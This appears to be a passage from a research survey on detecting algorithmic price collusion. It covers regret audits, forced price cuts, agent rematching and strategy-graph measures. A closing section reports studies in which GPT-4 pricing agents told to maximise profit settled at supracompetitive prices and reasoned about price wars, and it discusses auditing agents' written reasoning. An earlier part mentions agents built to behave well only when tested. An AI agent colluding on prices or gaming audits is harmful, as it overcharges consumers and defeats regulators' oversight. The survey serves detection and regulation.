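| $k$ | Number of prices on the list | 2 | Doubling it multiplies them by about 5 |
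| $\bar p$ | Highest price | 8 | Doubling it multiplies them by 4 |
| $\bar r$ | Target regret | 0.1 | Halving it multiplies them by 4 |
| $\underline\pi$ | Lowest probability of charging any price | 0.1 | Halving it multiplies them by almost 4 |
| $\alpha$ | Permitted chance of a wrong verdict | 0.05 | Cutting it to 0.01 adds about a third |

Under the example values, the audit needs about 31 million rounds, even with only two prices. After 100,000 rounds, the error margin would still be about 1.8, above the pass mark of 0.2, so a perfectly competitive seller would fail.

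If demand were stable, 10,000 rounds would include about 1,000 at a price of 6, enough to estimate the share of customers who buy at that price to within about 3 percentage points. The formula requires far more rounds because it covers the worst case, including demand that changes arbitrarily between rounds. Hartline's review, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), presents the formula mainly as a guide to how the amount of data needed depends on each quantity. For now, the audit best suits online markets with very frequent sales.

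### Why low regret counts as competition

Requiring low calibrated regret means applying the standard behind the competitive benchmark to a single seller. Any seller can meet this standard by using known algorithms that bring its calibrated regret towards zero whatever its rivals do.

A cartel held together by punishment fails this standard because the audit compares profits at the rival's current price and ignores any price war that might follow an undercut. At the monopoly price in the two-seller logit market, the regret is 0.075 per period.

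Regret can be small even when prices are far too high. If both sellers charge 1.70, their collusion index is about 0.7, but either seller could gain at most 0.017 in profit, or about 6%, by undercutting the other. To detect this case, an auditor needs a very low regret target, and therefore much more data.

If every seller has low calibrated regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of prices, possibly linked by shared signals, in which no seller could gain by consistently replacing any price it charges with another. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) describes the result as a fully competitive market. Low calibrated regret is a somewhat looser standard than the competitive benchmark, because a market can have correlated equilibria other than its static Nash outcomes.

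One seller passing the audit is weak evidence about the market as a whole. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, describes a market where one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution of high prices while its rival learns the best response. Both earn much more than they would under competition. Hartline argues that this is not collusion, because the rival is responding well to the market it faces. If the audit used accurate costs, the rival would pass and the seller with the fixed distribution would fail.

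### Correlated prices can pass

Correlated prices alone do not cause a seller to fail the audit. Hotels in a business district, for example, charge more on weekdays because they all know demand is higher then. If each hotel's weekday price is its best response to weekday conditions, they all pass.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that algorithms with low calibrated regret cannot always avoid such correlation. They illustrate the argument with a player who has three possible actions:

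| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff in state 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Payoff in state 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The market is in state 1 for the first half of the game and state 2 for the second. No single action earns more than zero on average over the whole game. A player with no calibrated regret must take action 1 throughout the first half, in case the state never changes. In the second half, it can take action 1 in at most half of the rounds, since otherwise replacing every action 1 with action 3 would have earned more, and it must take action 2 in the rest. The player therefore earns at least 0.25 per round on average, which is possible only because its actions follow the state.

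The full proof replaces the changing state with a rival that learns gradually. Hartline and colleagues conclude that a law against every implicit exchange of information between algorithms would also ban algorithms that learn to compete. They accept that their worst-case example may not resemble real markets. They propose instead to test data from deployed algorithms and give legal protection to the algorithms that pass, with closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data flows that pool competitors' sensitive information.

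### Why the best single price is too weak a comparison

A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the single best price in every round. The shortfall is called best-in-hindsight regret, and many common learning algorithms keep it low. But sellers can charge supracompetitive prices and still pass this audit.

In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's valuations of the two products are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. If seller 1 could not recognise these buyers, the competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55.

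Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, about 0.52, would earn it 0.177, so the seller has no regret on this measure. Its profit from the low-value buyers hides the profit it gives up by not undercutting its rival. Calibrated regret is computed separately for each price, and it is positive here because replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would raise the seller's profit to about 0.191.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the simpler comparison can fail even when neither seller has private information. In its example, one seller's algorithm favours whichever price would have earned most over its whole history, as many standard algorithms do. The other seller can use this to steer it towards high prices. Both then charge supracompetitive prices in a substantial share of rounds and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium,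 yet neither would have done better with a single fixed price. The two sellers could not both have low calibrated regret while pricing this way.

### When the auditor does not know the cost

Regret depends on the cost $c$ that the auditor assumes. The seller that charges 8 would gain $1-0.3c$ by charging 6 instead, and this gain falls to zero at a cost of 3.33.

| Assumed cost | Profit at 8 | Profit at 6 | Regret |
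|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 4.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| 3.33 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0 |

The auditor has to use the cost in the permitted range that is most favourable to the seller. If the range is 1 to 3, the seller's regret is 0.1. If it is 1 to 4, the regret is zero and the seller passes once its log is long enough, even if its true cost is 2. Economists face the same problem when they infer costs from demand.

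Changes in a seller's prices can narrow the range of costs that would clear the seller. Suppose that in quiet weeks, which make up half the log, the seller charges 5 and sells to 50% of buyers, when it could have charged 8 and sold to 25%. Charging 5 makes sense only if the cost is 2 or less, but charging 8 in the other weeks makes sense only if it is at least 3.33. No single cost justifies both prices, and regret is at least 0.17 whatever cost the auditor assumes. But the audit treats cost as constant, so an honest seller whose costs fall in quiet weeks could fail it.

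Economists have also inferred hidden values this way outside antitrust. Denis Nekipelov and colleagues estimated what winning an advertising auction was worth to each bidder by finding the value that minimized the regret from its bids. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, a later version of the method predicted how bidders would respond to changes such as a shift in supply better than classical econometric methods. That supports the inference for competing bidders, but a colluding seller violates the method's main assumption, so the inferred cost will be too high.

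### Q-learning agents that look competitive

In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues tested whether learning agents could pass in this way without anyone lying about costs. They used the same costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and the same buyers, but neither seller had private information. In each of 100 runs, two Q-learning agents chose among 19 prices for a million rounds. The agents kept no record of past prices, so they could not learn to punish undercutting.

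In most runs, the agents settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The seller with a cost of 0.1 earned 0.169 per round, compared with 0.159 under competition. Its estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, an auditor who knew the cost would flag the seller, while one who allowed costs up to 0.3 would clear it. A longer log would not help, because regret calculated at a suitably inflated cost shrinks over time, as it would for a competitive seller.

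The simulation compares estimated regret with the pass mark without adding the error margin. If the agents tried all 19 prices equally often when experimenting, that margin would be about 150 at 95% confidence, in a market where no price exceeds 0.95. With the margin included, even a competitive seller would fail the audit after a million rounds. The experiment demonstrates the problem with unknown costs, but it does not show that the complete audit works on a log of that length.

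Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating the seller's costs to narrow the permitted range. They also suggest requiring pricing vendors to log the costs their clients enter. Logging would catch an algorithm that reaches high prices from a true cost, but not a seller who enters a false one.

### Prices the seller never charged

The 2024 audit requires the seller to give every price on the list some chance of being chosen in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement and calculates the highest regret consistent with the log, which the paper calls pessimistic regret.

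The calculation relies on demand never rising when the price does. If the seller never charged a particular price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much at that price as at the nearest lower price it did charge. If it charged no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought. The rest of the audit is the same, except that $\underline\pi$ is now the lowest probability among the prices the seller charged.

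A shop that charges 2.99 but avoids 3.00 loses almost nothing under this rule, because it missed at most an extra cent per sale. Larger gaps between tested prices can add more regret. Suppose the seller in the main example has tried 6 and 8 but never 7. The auditor has to allow that 70% of buyers might have paid 7, which would have earned an average profit of 3.5 per round at a unit cost of 2. Regret in each round at 8 then rises from 0.4 to 1.1.

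A seller that always charges 8 would do even worse in the audit. The auditor can't rule out that every buyer would have bought at 6 and that as many would have bought at 10 as at 8, so the seller could fail even if 8 is the competitive price. The refinement helps sellers that skip a few prices, but not those that never vary their price.

Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient and still reliably fail sellers with high regret. They also show how an auditor can estimate the probabilities when the logs omit them, using how often each price appears over a period. This works as long as the algorithm changes slowly, but there is not yet a test for whether it does.

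### The pricing wrapper

In *Regulating Collusion*, Chassang and Ortner (2022) propose preventing high regret instead of looking for it afterwards. A firm would run its pricing agent inside a program called a pricing wrapper. The wrapper records the firm's cost, the agent's recommended price, the price charged and the profit. It sometimes tries other prices, and it estimates, for each cost and price charged, how much the firm would have gained from each alternative price or from following the agent's recommendation.

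If the agent kept recommending a price of 8 in the main example, the wrapper would switch to 6, which earns 0.4 more per round. But the agent may have useful information, such as news that a rival is out of stock. If its recommendations earn more than any rule based on cost alone, the wrapper will eventually follow them most of the time.

If every seller used such a wrapper, prices would approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot market, and the agents could not sustain collusion through future rewards and punishments. A regulator would not have to understand the agents or approve them in advance. The wrapper also allows costs to change from round to round, but it relies on the costs the firm gives it, so a firm that entered inflated costs would still get inflated prices.

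These guarantees hold only in the long run. Chassang and Ortner leave open how long the wrapper would take to work, which markets it would suit and whether it would harm competitive sellers in the meantime.

### Can an auditor trust the log?

Reweighting works only if the agent drew its prices from the logged probabilities. Suppose the seller logs a 10% chance of charging 6 but offers that price only to buyers it expects to refuse. Sales at 6 will look poor, and the estimated regret will disappear. Hartline and colleagues argue that modern cryptography makes it easy for a seller to commit to honest draws and prove that it made them. For example, the seller could deposit a sealed list of random numbers before the buyers arrive. This would not prove that the logged sales are genuine, so the auditor would also need to check payment records.

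A log covers only what the agent did in the market. Auditing the log has an advantage over testing the agent on artificial inputs, because a seller could design the agent to behave well in tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. But a seller that tossed a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm would pass if the competitive one ran. Hartline and colleagues accept this result, since the audit is meant to assess conduct and no log can show what an unused algorithm would have done.

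### The cost of experimenting

A seller whose algorithm does not experiment enough can add a small chance of charging a random price from the list. With 15 prices, giving each at least a 0.1% chance requires it to choose at random in 1.5% of rounds. Hartline and colleagues show that this adds no more than 1.5% of the highest price to average regret, provided the original algorithm still works well when it misses a few rounds.

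Experimenting less with random prices costs the seller less, but the auditor then needs more data. Random prices create regret, so a stricter regret target also limits how much the seller can experiment. If the auditor halves the target and the seller halves its experimentation to match, the audit needs about 16 times as many rounds.

### Changing demand and long-term pricing

The sales estimates remain unbiased when demand changes, because the auditor weights each sale by the probabilities for that round. But the audit can detect that a seller knew about a change only if the seller's prices reflect it. A seller that knows when demand is weak could charge the same high price all year and pass, as long as that price is the best response to average conditions. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this limit, along with the problem of inflated costs, and compare it to a court's inability to know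 what a manager was thinking.

Honest sellers can also fail the audit because they are planning for the long term. Chassang and Ortner give the examples of a firm that prices low to build market share and gain experience, and another that prices high because a backlog would raise its later costs. The regret calculation counts only current profit, so it treats both prices as mistakes. Correcting it would require estimating how each sale affects the firm's future profit, which is much harder to verify than an invoice.

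### Honest mistakes

A seller that prices badly can have high regret without colluding. Hartline and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, since good algorithms are readily available and a firm that wants to maximise profit has little reason to use a bad one. This argument is more convincing for a large online retailer than for a small shop with a simple cost-plus rule. The target also has to allow for the mistakes a good algorithm makes while learning, as with the safe tests on bids.

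The audit also cannot distinguish a careless seller from one that is manipulating the market. Hartline acknowledges this and concludes that regulators would need to act against both. The economist Mallesh Pai told Quanta Magazine that it is very hard for a regulator to object to prices without some notion of a threat or an agreement.

The sellers in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* could also fail the audit. They left their rival's price out of their demand estimates. If that error led both to charge the monopoly price in the logit market, each would have the same regret as a cartel member charging that price.

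## Testing the algorithm directly: forced price cuts, rematching and response graphs

A cartel member and a seller that overprices by mistake can produce the same log, because a log records only situations that arose in the market. An auditor who can run the sellers' pricing agents in a simulation can create other situations, such as a sudden price cut by one seller, and see how its rival reacts.

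### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested their Q-learning agents with a forced price cut. Once a pair of agents had settled on prices, the researchers made one undercut the other for one period, at the price that would earn it the most in that period. It then went back to its learned policy, the rule that sets an agent's next price from the last pair of prices. The rival followed its own learned policy throughout.

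On average over 1,000 sessions, the rival lowered its price immediately. Both agents then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases returned to the old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the undercutter earned less in total than if it had not cut its price.

The two agents most often settled on a price of about 1.78. If one of them cuts its price to 1.58, its profit for that period rises from 0.322 to 0.353, according to the logit formula. In the next period, the rival charged about 1.54 on average and the undercutter about 1.55, which gives the undercutter a profit of about 0.25. The undercutter therefore loses about twice as much in the second period as it gained in the first, and prices take several more periods to recover.

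The agents never learned the grim trigger, a strategy that punishes any price cut with permanently low prices. Calvano and colleagues explain that agents experiment while they learn, so a pair using this strategy would soon have set off the punishment by accident and become stuck at low prices.

A fall in the rival's price does not prove punishment. A seller that cares only about current profit also cuts its price when undercut, because its old price now loses too many customers. But the size of its cut would depend on the other seller's new price. In this market, it would respond to a price of 1.43 with about 1.46 and to 1.74 with about 1.59. The Q-learning agents that had settled at 1.78 responded to either price with about 1.54 on average.

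The undercutter also moved to an average price between 1.55 and 1.58, whatever price it had just charged. After a small forced cut, both prices therefore fell below the forced price before they recovered. Calvano and colleagues argue that this dip fits punishment rather than a system drifting back to its resting point. They also found that agents punished more harshly under the learning settings that produced higher profits (a correlation of 0.76). But the pattern would also fit an agent that charges a fairly low default price in any unfamiliar situation.

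These agents could see each other's prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues trained Q-learning agents that had less information about their rivals, and found that both undercutting and falls in demand set off price wars. A price war therefore does not prove that anyone undercut, so an auditor running this test needs to hold demand constant.

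### Seeming collusion

A forced price cut tests one alternative at a time. Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best possible policy against the rival's learned policy and compared it with the agent's own. In about half of the sessions, neither agent could have done better in the situations that occurred. Across all sessions, agents fell short of the best achievable payoff by 0.2% on average.

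This check differs from the regret audit of a seller's log because it includes the rival's reactions. Looking at profit with and without those reactions helps to separate three cases:

| Effect of undercutting on current profit | Effect on total profit after the rival reacts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Loss | The rival's reaction keeps the price high |
| Gain | Gain | The seller has missed an opportunity |
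| Loss | Loss | The seller's price is already its best response |

Economists use the terms "seeming" or "spurious" collusion when prices stay high because agents have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. A Q-learning agent can fail to learn this through bad luck. Suppose it tries a price of 1.58 early on, when its rival happens to be trying 1.43. It sells little, so it lowers its estimate of the profit from charging 1.58. If random exploration fades before the agent has tried 1.58 often enough to correct the estimate, it will keep charging a higher price even though undercutting would be more profitable.

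Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated agents that buy and sell a storable good, and applied the model to batteries. The agents quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that such results could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms, and that a regulator could bring prices down by intervening while the agents learn.

In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) studied the agents of Calvano and colleagues in a simpler market with only two prices. They report that the agents did not systematically learn to collude, and that many of the high prices did not depend on rewards and punishments. They also argue that non-collusive strategies can produce the same fall and recovery in prices after a forced cut. They conclude that Q-learning gives no reason for alarm, though they think someone could build a better algorithm that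 learns to collude.

The best-response calculation is stronger evidence than the fall and recovery in prices, because it covers every alternative policy. In the half of the sessions where both agents were doing as well as they could against each other, the average collusion index was 0.85. At such prices a seller could nearly always earn more today by undercutting, so undercutting can be a bad choice only because of how its rival later reacts. This argument does not cover the other half of the sessions, where the agents were close to their best responses but had not reached them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no threat of punishment behind the high prices of the pairs they trained, so economists have not settled how common genuine collusion is among these agents.

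Part of the disagreement is about how agents learn. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that agents reach competitive prices if they also work out what they would have earned at other prices. In reply, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, attributed the difference to how the algorithms explore, and maintained that those exploring at random learn genuine collusion. In a later paper with almost the same title, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that learning agents sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible. Both sides therefore agree that high prices among learning agents may or may not result from collusion.

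### The same tests in an electricity market

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used forced deviations and best responses in a simulated electricity market, where four generating companies sell power over a small network. Each company's agent learns how steeply to raise its bid above cost as it supplies more. The agent receives data on its own output, its own profit and the price at every point of the network, but not on its rivals' bids.

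They trained agents in 18 versions of the market, with different levels of demand, differences in cost and limits on the power lines. To choose cases for testing, they looked for prices that were stable and above the competitive level, and for agents with an unused chance to earn more. They measured that chance by the best-response gain, the proportional rise in an agent's profit if it switched to its best bid while the others kept theirs:

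$$\text{best-response gain}=\frac{\text{profit at best bid}-\text{current profit}}{\text{current profit}}$$

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou also measured co-movement, the correlation between agents' bids and between changes in those bids. Demand and costs never changed in the simulation, so they could not have made the bids move together. Both change constantly in real markets, so co-movement there would be much weaker evidence. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used these measures only to choose cases and set no level at which either would indicate collusion.

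They then ran three tests on the three most suspicious cases. In the first, they made one agent switch to its most profitable bid in each round and watched how its rivals responded. In the second, they retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. In the third, they started from the learned bids and repeatedly let each agent in turn switch to its best response.

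| Market | Rivals' reaction to the undercutter | Agents retrained without memory or foresight | Profits when all agents keep best-responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | They bid lower, then return | No systematic fall in bids, but the punishment disappears | Rise at first, then mostly fall below the starting level |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of the three bid lower, then return | No systematic fall in bids, but the punishment disappears | Rise at first, then fall below the starting level |
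| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear reaction | Bids close to before, still no reaction | No such pattern |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou consider the two low-demand cases consistent with tacit collusion. They attribute the high prices in the third case to market power from the network, since a company can charge more when full power lines keep out its rivals' electricity. Measuring the markup alone would not have distinguished the third case from the other two.

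The second test is weaker evidence of collusion than Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest. They expected bids to fall once agents could no longer remember an undercut or gain from punishing one. The punishment disappeared, which they counted as support for collusion, but bids did not systematically fall. If agents bid about as high when they cannot punish, punishment may contribute little to the price. The researchers accept that network limits partly explain the high bids in these cases too.

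The third test cannot distinguish collusion from error. Suppose two sellers in the logit market both charge 1.70 by mistake. The first to undercut raises its profit from 0.304 to 0.321, and continued undercutting then lowers both sellers' profits to 0.223. This is the pattern the test is meant to detect, even though the sellers had not avoided undercutting out of concern for how the other might respond.

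### Retraining one agent against a fixed rival

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, proposes retraining as a test. Once two agents have settled, the auditor switches off one agent's learning, which fixes its policy, and makes the other start exploring from scratch. In Courthoud's simulations, the retrained agent learned to exploit its fixed rival and earned more than before. When the rival always charged the competitive price, retraining brought no gain. Courthoud therefore treats a gain from retraining as a sign of collusion.

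The comparison with a competitive rival is a weak check of the test, because an agent that already charges its best response to a rival fixed at the competitive price has nothing left to learn. A more demanding check would use agents that charge too much by mistake. When retrained, they would learn that undercutting is profitable, and the test would flag them even though they had never coordinated.

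The retraining test can also miss an effective cartel. Under the grim trigger, undercutting the monopoly price is unprofitable, so a retrained agent that learns well will return to that price. The same applies to the half of Calvano and colleagues' sessions in which neither agent could gain by changing its strategy. Their small average shortfall suggests that agents should gain little from retraining in their market, yet Courthoud reports higher profits after retraining. His listed settings include 5 prices instead of 15 and stronger competition, which may explain some of the difference.

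Courthoud considers the experiment infeasible in a real market, because exploration is expensive and every rival would have to stop learning in the meantime. He therefore designed a version that needs only one firm's past data. For each situation and price, the auditor takes the most recent profit the agent earned there and the situation that followed. The auditor uses these records to calculate the policy that would have earned the most, then runs it against the rival to see whether it does better.

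This works only because the agent's exploration left records of unusual situations. But some of those records may date from when the rival was still experimenting, and so misrepresent its current behavior. In the standard market, the recalculated policy charged more competitive prices but did not earn significantly more. Courthoud suggests that the policy had overfitted, adapting to chance patterns in the data. His online summary of *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* calls the test "extremely successful", which is hard to reconcile with that result.

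### Agents that punish themselves

Hiding rivals' prices is meant to stop agents from punishing undercutting, but it does not always keep prices competitive. For this simple market, Harrington suggested prohibiting algorithms that base their prices on a rival's past prices, though he did not recommend such a rule in practice. Courthoud trained agents that saw only their own last price, and they still settled closer to the monopoly price than to the competitive one.

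When Courthoud forced one of these agents to undercut its rival, the rival did not react, since it could not see the cut. The first agent then lowered its price even further before returning to the old level. It lost profit as a result, as if the rival had punished it.

This behaviour lasts because of how the agent learns. Suppose it undercuts once by chance and earns more in that period. It then values its new situation by the best continuation it has found so far, which is a still lower price followed by a return to the high one. The whole sequence earns less than keeping the high price, so the agent rates undercutting as the worse choice. Undercutting again in the next period would be profitable, but the agent would discover this only by exploring twice in a row. If it explores in 1% of periods, that happens in at most one pair of periods in 10,000.

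An auditor who forces a price cut therefore has to record which agent reacts, as well as whether the undercutter loses money. Courthoud reads Harrington's definition of collusion as covering these agents, though he calls the point debatable. If the definition requires rivals to react, these agents are not colluding, because neither agent's conduct depends on the other's.

### Rematching separately trained agents

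Pricing policies learned together may sustain collusion only with each other. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) matched policies from separate training runs and found that collusion broke down. They argue that agents overfit to the rival they trained with.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn repeated the experiment with 500 new pairs, each combining agents from two different training runs. They froze both agents' strategies and let them compete for 1,000 periods. The average collusion index was 0.65 for pairs that had trained together and 0.14 for the rematched pairs.

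The result weakens Calvano and colleagues' argument that offline training could prepare agents to collude as soon as they enter a real market. An agent that a firm trains privately against a simulated rival will meet a different rival in the market. But real agents may keep learning after they meet. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) presents a framework for studying this, in which each agent starts with a pretrained policy and a way of adapting it during play. The starting policies include competitive, naively cooperative and robustly collusive ones.

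An auditor could also use rematching to find out why a price is high. If the price falls when a seller's agent faces an unfamiliar rival, the high price depended on the original pairing of agents. If the price stays high, the agent may have a fixed rule or a mistaken estimate of demand that leads it to overcharge whichever rival it faces.

Agents can remain collusive after being rematched with unfamiliar rivals if their policies are simple enough. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that this happened in some settings when agents could see only their own past price. Limiting what agents could see forced them to learn simpler patterns, which also worked with new rivals. Hiding rivals' prices could therefore make high prices more robust in some markets.

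### Turning policies into a graph

If the number of market states is limited, an auditor who can query frozen agents can find the price each would charge in every state, instead of choosing which price cuts to try. Eschenbaum and Meylahn record the results as a strategy graph. Each node is a market state, which in their examples is the last pair of prices, and an arrow leads from each state to the one that follows when both agents charge the prices their policies select.

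Every state has exactly one outgoing arrow, so following the arrows always leads to an attractor, which is either a single state that repeats or a loop of states. A graph can have several attractors, each with its own set of states leading to it.

Their smallest example is the logit market with only three prices: the competitive price of 1.47, the monopoly price of 1.93 and the midpoint, 1.70. Two sellers can form nine price pairs, so the graph has nine states. In a competitive equilibrium, both sellers charge 1.47 whatever happened before, so every state leads directly to the one where both prices are 1.47.

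In one collusive equilibrium, both sellers charge 1.93. If seller 1 cuts its price to 1.70, both sellers charge 1.47 in the next period and then go back to 1.93. Seller 1 gains about 0.07 from the cut in the first period and loses about 0.11 from the punishment in the second. After every other departure from 1.93, both sellers also charge 1.47 before returning to 1.93.

Betweenness measures how many routes pass through one state. For a state $v$,

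$$b(v)=\text{number of states whose path to the attractor includes } v$$

Each path includes its starting state. Maximum betweenness is the highest value of $b(v)$ outside the attractor. In the competitive graph, each state outside the attractor lies only on its own path, so the maximum is 1. In the collusive graph, the punishment state lies on its own path and on the paths of seven other states, so the maximum is 8.

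Attractor in-degree counts the arrows that enter the attractor, including the one from the attractor to itself. If the attractor is a loop of several states, the in-degree is the average for those states. The competitive attractor has an in-degree of 9, while the collusive one has 2, because only the punishment state and the attractor itself lead directly to it.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn calculated these measures for all 101 equilibria of the three-price game. They sorted the equilibria by the price at the attractor that most states lead to:

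| | Competitive example | Collusive example | Average, 28 competitive | Average, 48 partly collusive | Average, 25 fully collusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | 1 | 8 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Attractor in-degree | 9 | 2 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Average steps to the attractor | 0.89 | 1.67 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.96 |

An auditor could calculate the measures from a graph whose states were labelled only with code numbers, without knowing demand, costs or even the prices.

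### Graphs of learned policies

To see whether learned policies have the same structure, Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with 15 prices, which gives 225 states. They varied the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.95 so that some pairs would compete and others collude. They repeated the analysis with a different learning algorithm, decentralized Q-learning, and with the rematched pairs. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the collusion index.

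| Policies | Number | Maximum betweenness | Attractor in-degree | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria of the three-price game | 101 | +0.94 | −0.83 | +0.87 |
| Q-learning pairs | 1,800 | +0.67 | −0.67 | +0.57 |
| Decentralized Q-learning pairs | 600 | +0.66 | −0.41 | +0.55 |
| Trained and rematched pairs together | 1,000 | +0.69 | −0.60 | +0.18 |
| Rematched pairs alone | 500 | +0.06 | −0.46 | +0.21 |

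A correlation of 0.67 means the measure accounts for a little under half of the variation in the index, so it is a rough guide to any single pair. It is more informative among agents that value the future highly. At a discount factor of 0.95, the correlation for betweenness is +0.73. Among the pairs with an index above 0.8, the median maximum betweenness is 223 out of 224, so in at least half of those pairs nearly every route back to the high price runs through one state. At a discount factor of 0.1, where few pairs collude, neither measure correlates with the index.

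Betweenness can mislead when agents are rematched. The rematched pairs' prices were close to competitive, but their average maximum betweenness was still 89, because each agent kept the punishments it had learned with its former partner. An auditor relying on betweenness might therefore flag two sellers that have never held a high price together. In-degree was more reliable within this group.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn report correlations but no false-positive rates, power or cut-off that would apply across markets, so an agency could not say how many competitive sellers a given value would flag. A bottleneck also doesn't have to be a punishment. Suppose a seller's software returns to a standard price for one period whenever it meets unexpected data, then resumes normal pricing. Nearly every path would run through that standard price, even if normal pricing were competitive.

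### Punishments that never end

The graph measures fail when sellers punish undercutting permanently. Under the grim trigger, the state in which both sellers charge 1.93 leads to itself, and the other eight states all end with both charging 1.47, so the graph splits into two separate parts. Eschenbaum and Meylahn analyse the larger part, which looks exactly like competition, even though sellers that start at 1.93 stay there as long as nobody undercuts.

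In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria in the competitive group are cartels with a permanent punishment, so the figures for that group mostly describe such cartels. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn instead analysed the part of each graph with the highest price, the correlation for betweenness fell from +0.94 to +0.02, while that for in-degree stayed at −0.69.

This blind spot may matter less for learning agents. Calvano and colleagues' agents never learned the grim trigger, and in 92% of sessions they returned to their usual prices from every state. The blind spot matters more for software whose rules a person wrote. An auditor who knows the current prices can look up which part of the graph the sellers are in. A forced price cut from there would reveal the trigger, because prices would fall and never recover.

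A preprint by Zhou, *Beyond Price Traces* (2026), brings prices back into the graph. According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, it combines tests on past prices with a graph of frozen policies, classifies attractors by price level and by how many states lead to them, and studies ways to remove the high-priced ones. An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), describes a similar score. A simple version would be

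$$\text{risk}=\sum_k \beta_k\,\max(0,\;e_k-\tau)$$

where $e_k$ is how far the average price at attractor $k$ lies between the competitive benchmark (0) and the monopoly one (1), $\beta_k$ is the share of states leading there, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, the collusive example above would score 0.8. The grim trigger would score only 0.09, because just one state in nine leads to the high price.

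Such a score would not flag competitive software for having a bottleneck. But the auditor must estimate both benchmarks to compute it, which requires estimating demand and costs. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's measures don't need these estimates.

### Applying the tests to deployed software

Real pricing agents are harder to map than these simulated ones. If $n$ sellers each choose among $m$ prices and remember the last $l$ periods, the graph has $m^{nl}$ states. With 15 prices, two sellers with one period of memory have 225 states, while four sellers with two periods have about 2.6 billion. An auditor could query only a sample of these and might miss the few states that make up a punishment. Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that a learning algorithm could not handle so many states either and would probably work from a simpler summary of past prices. An auditor who knew that summary could map a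 much smaller graph.

Some agents also choose prices partly at random. Each state then has several possible successors, and the auditor has to query the agents in that state many times to estimate how likely each one is. Language models are difficult to test because their output varies and a small change in the wording of the price history could change the price they choose. If an agent is still learning, a frozen copy represents it only at one date, and two agents that compete today might learn to collude next month.

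The auditor must also check that the copy it tests is the program the seller uses. It could feed the copy the situations recorded in the seller's logs and compare the copy's prices with those the seller charged. But if no rival has ever undercut the seller, the logs contain no response to undercutting, and a copy with its punishment removed would match them perfectly.

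## Detecting coordination in agents' messages, reasoning and internal activity

Pricing agents built on language models are harder to query than Q-learning agents, but they leave evidence that a Q-learning agent's table of numbers does not contain. An auditor may be able to read the instructions a firm gave its agent, the messages agents exchanged and the reasoning each agent wrote before choosing a price. An auditor with access to the model itself can also measure the internal numerical activity that produced the messages and reasoning.

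### Price wars in the agents' plans

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer opened this line of research with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They instructed GPT-4 agents selling in the logit market to maximise profit, without mentioning cooperation. Each agent could write plans for itself and read them in later periods. Prices settled well above the competitive level, by 30–40% according to *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025). Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how far prices rose, and Fish and her co-authors identified worries about price wars as one cause of the high prices.

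If an agent holds its price because it fears a price war, it expects its rivals to react to a cut, which is close to Harrington's definition of collusion. An investigator who found this reasoning in an agent's plans would learn something about what sustains the price, which is seldom clear from price data. The reasoning would not be evidence of an agreement, since a seller can fear a price war without having agreed to anything. An agent can also write that it fears a price war and then undercut its rival.

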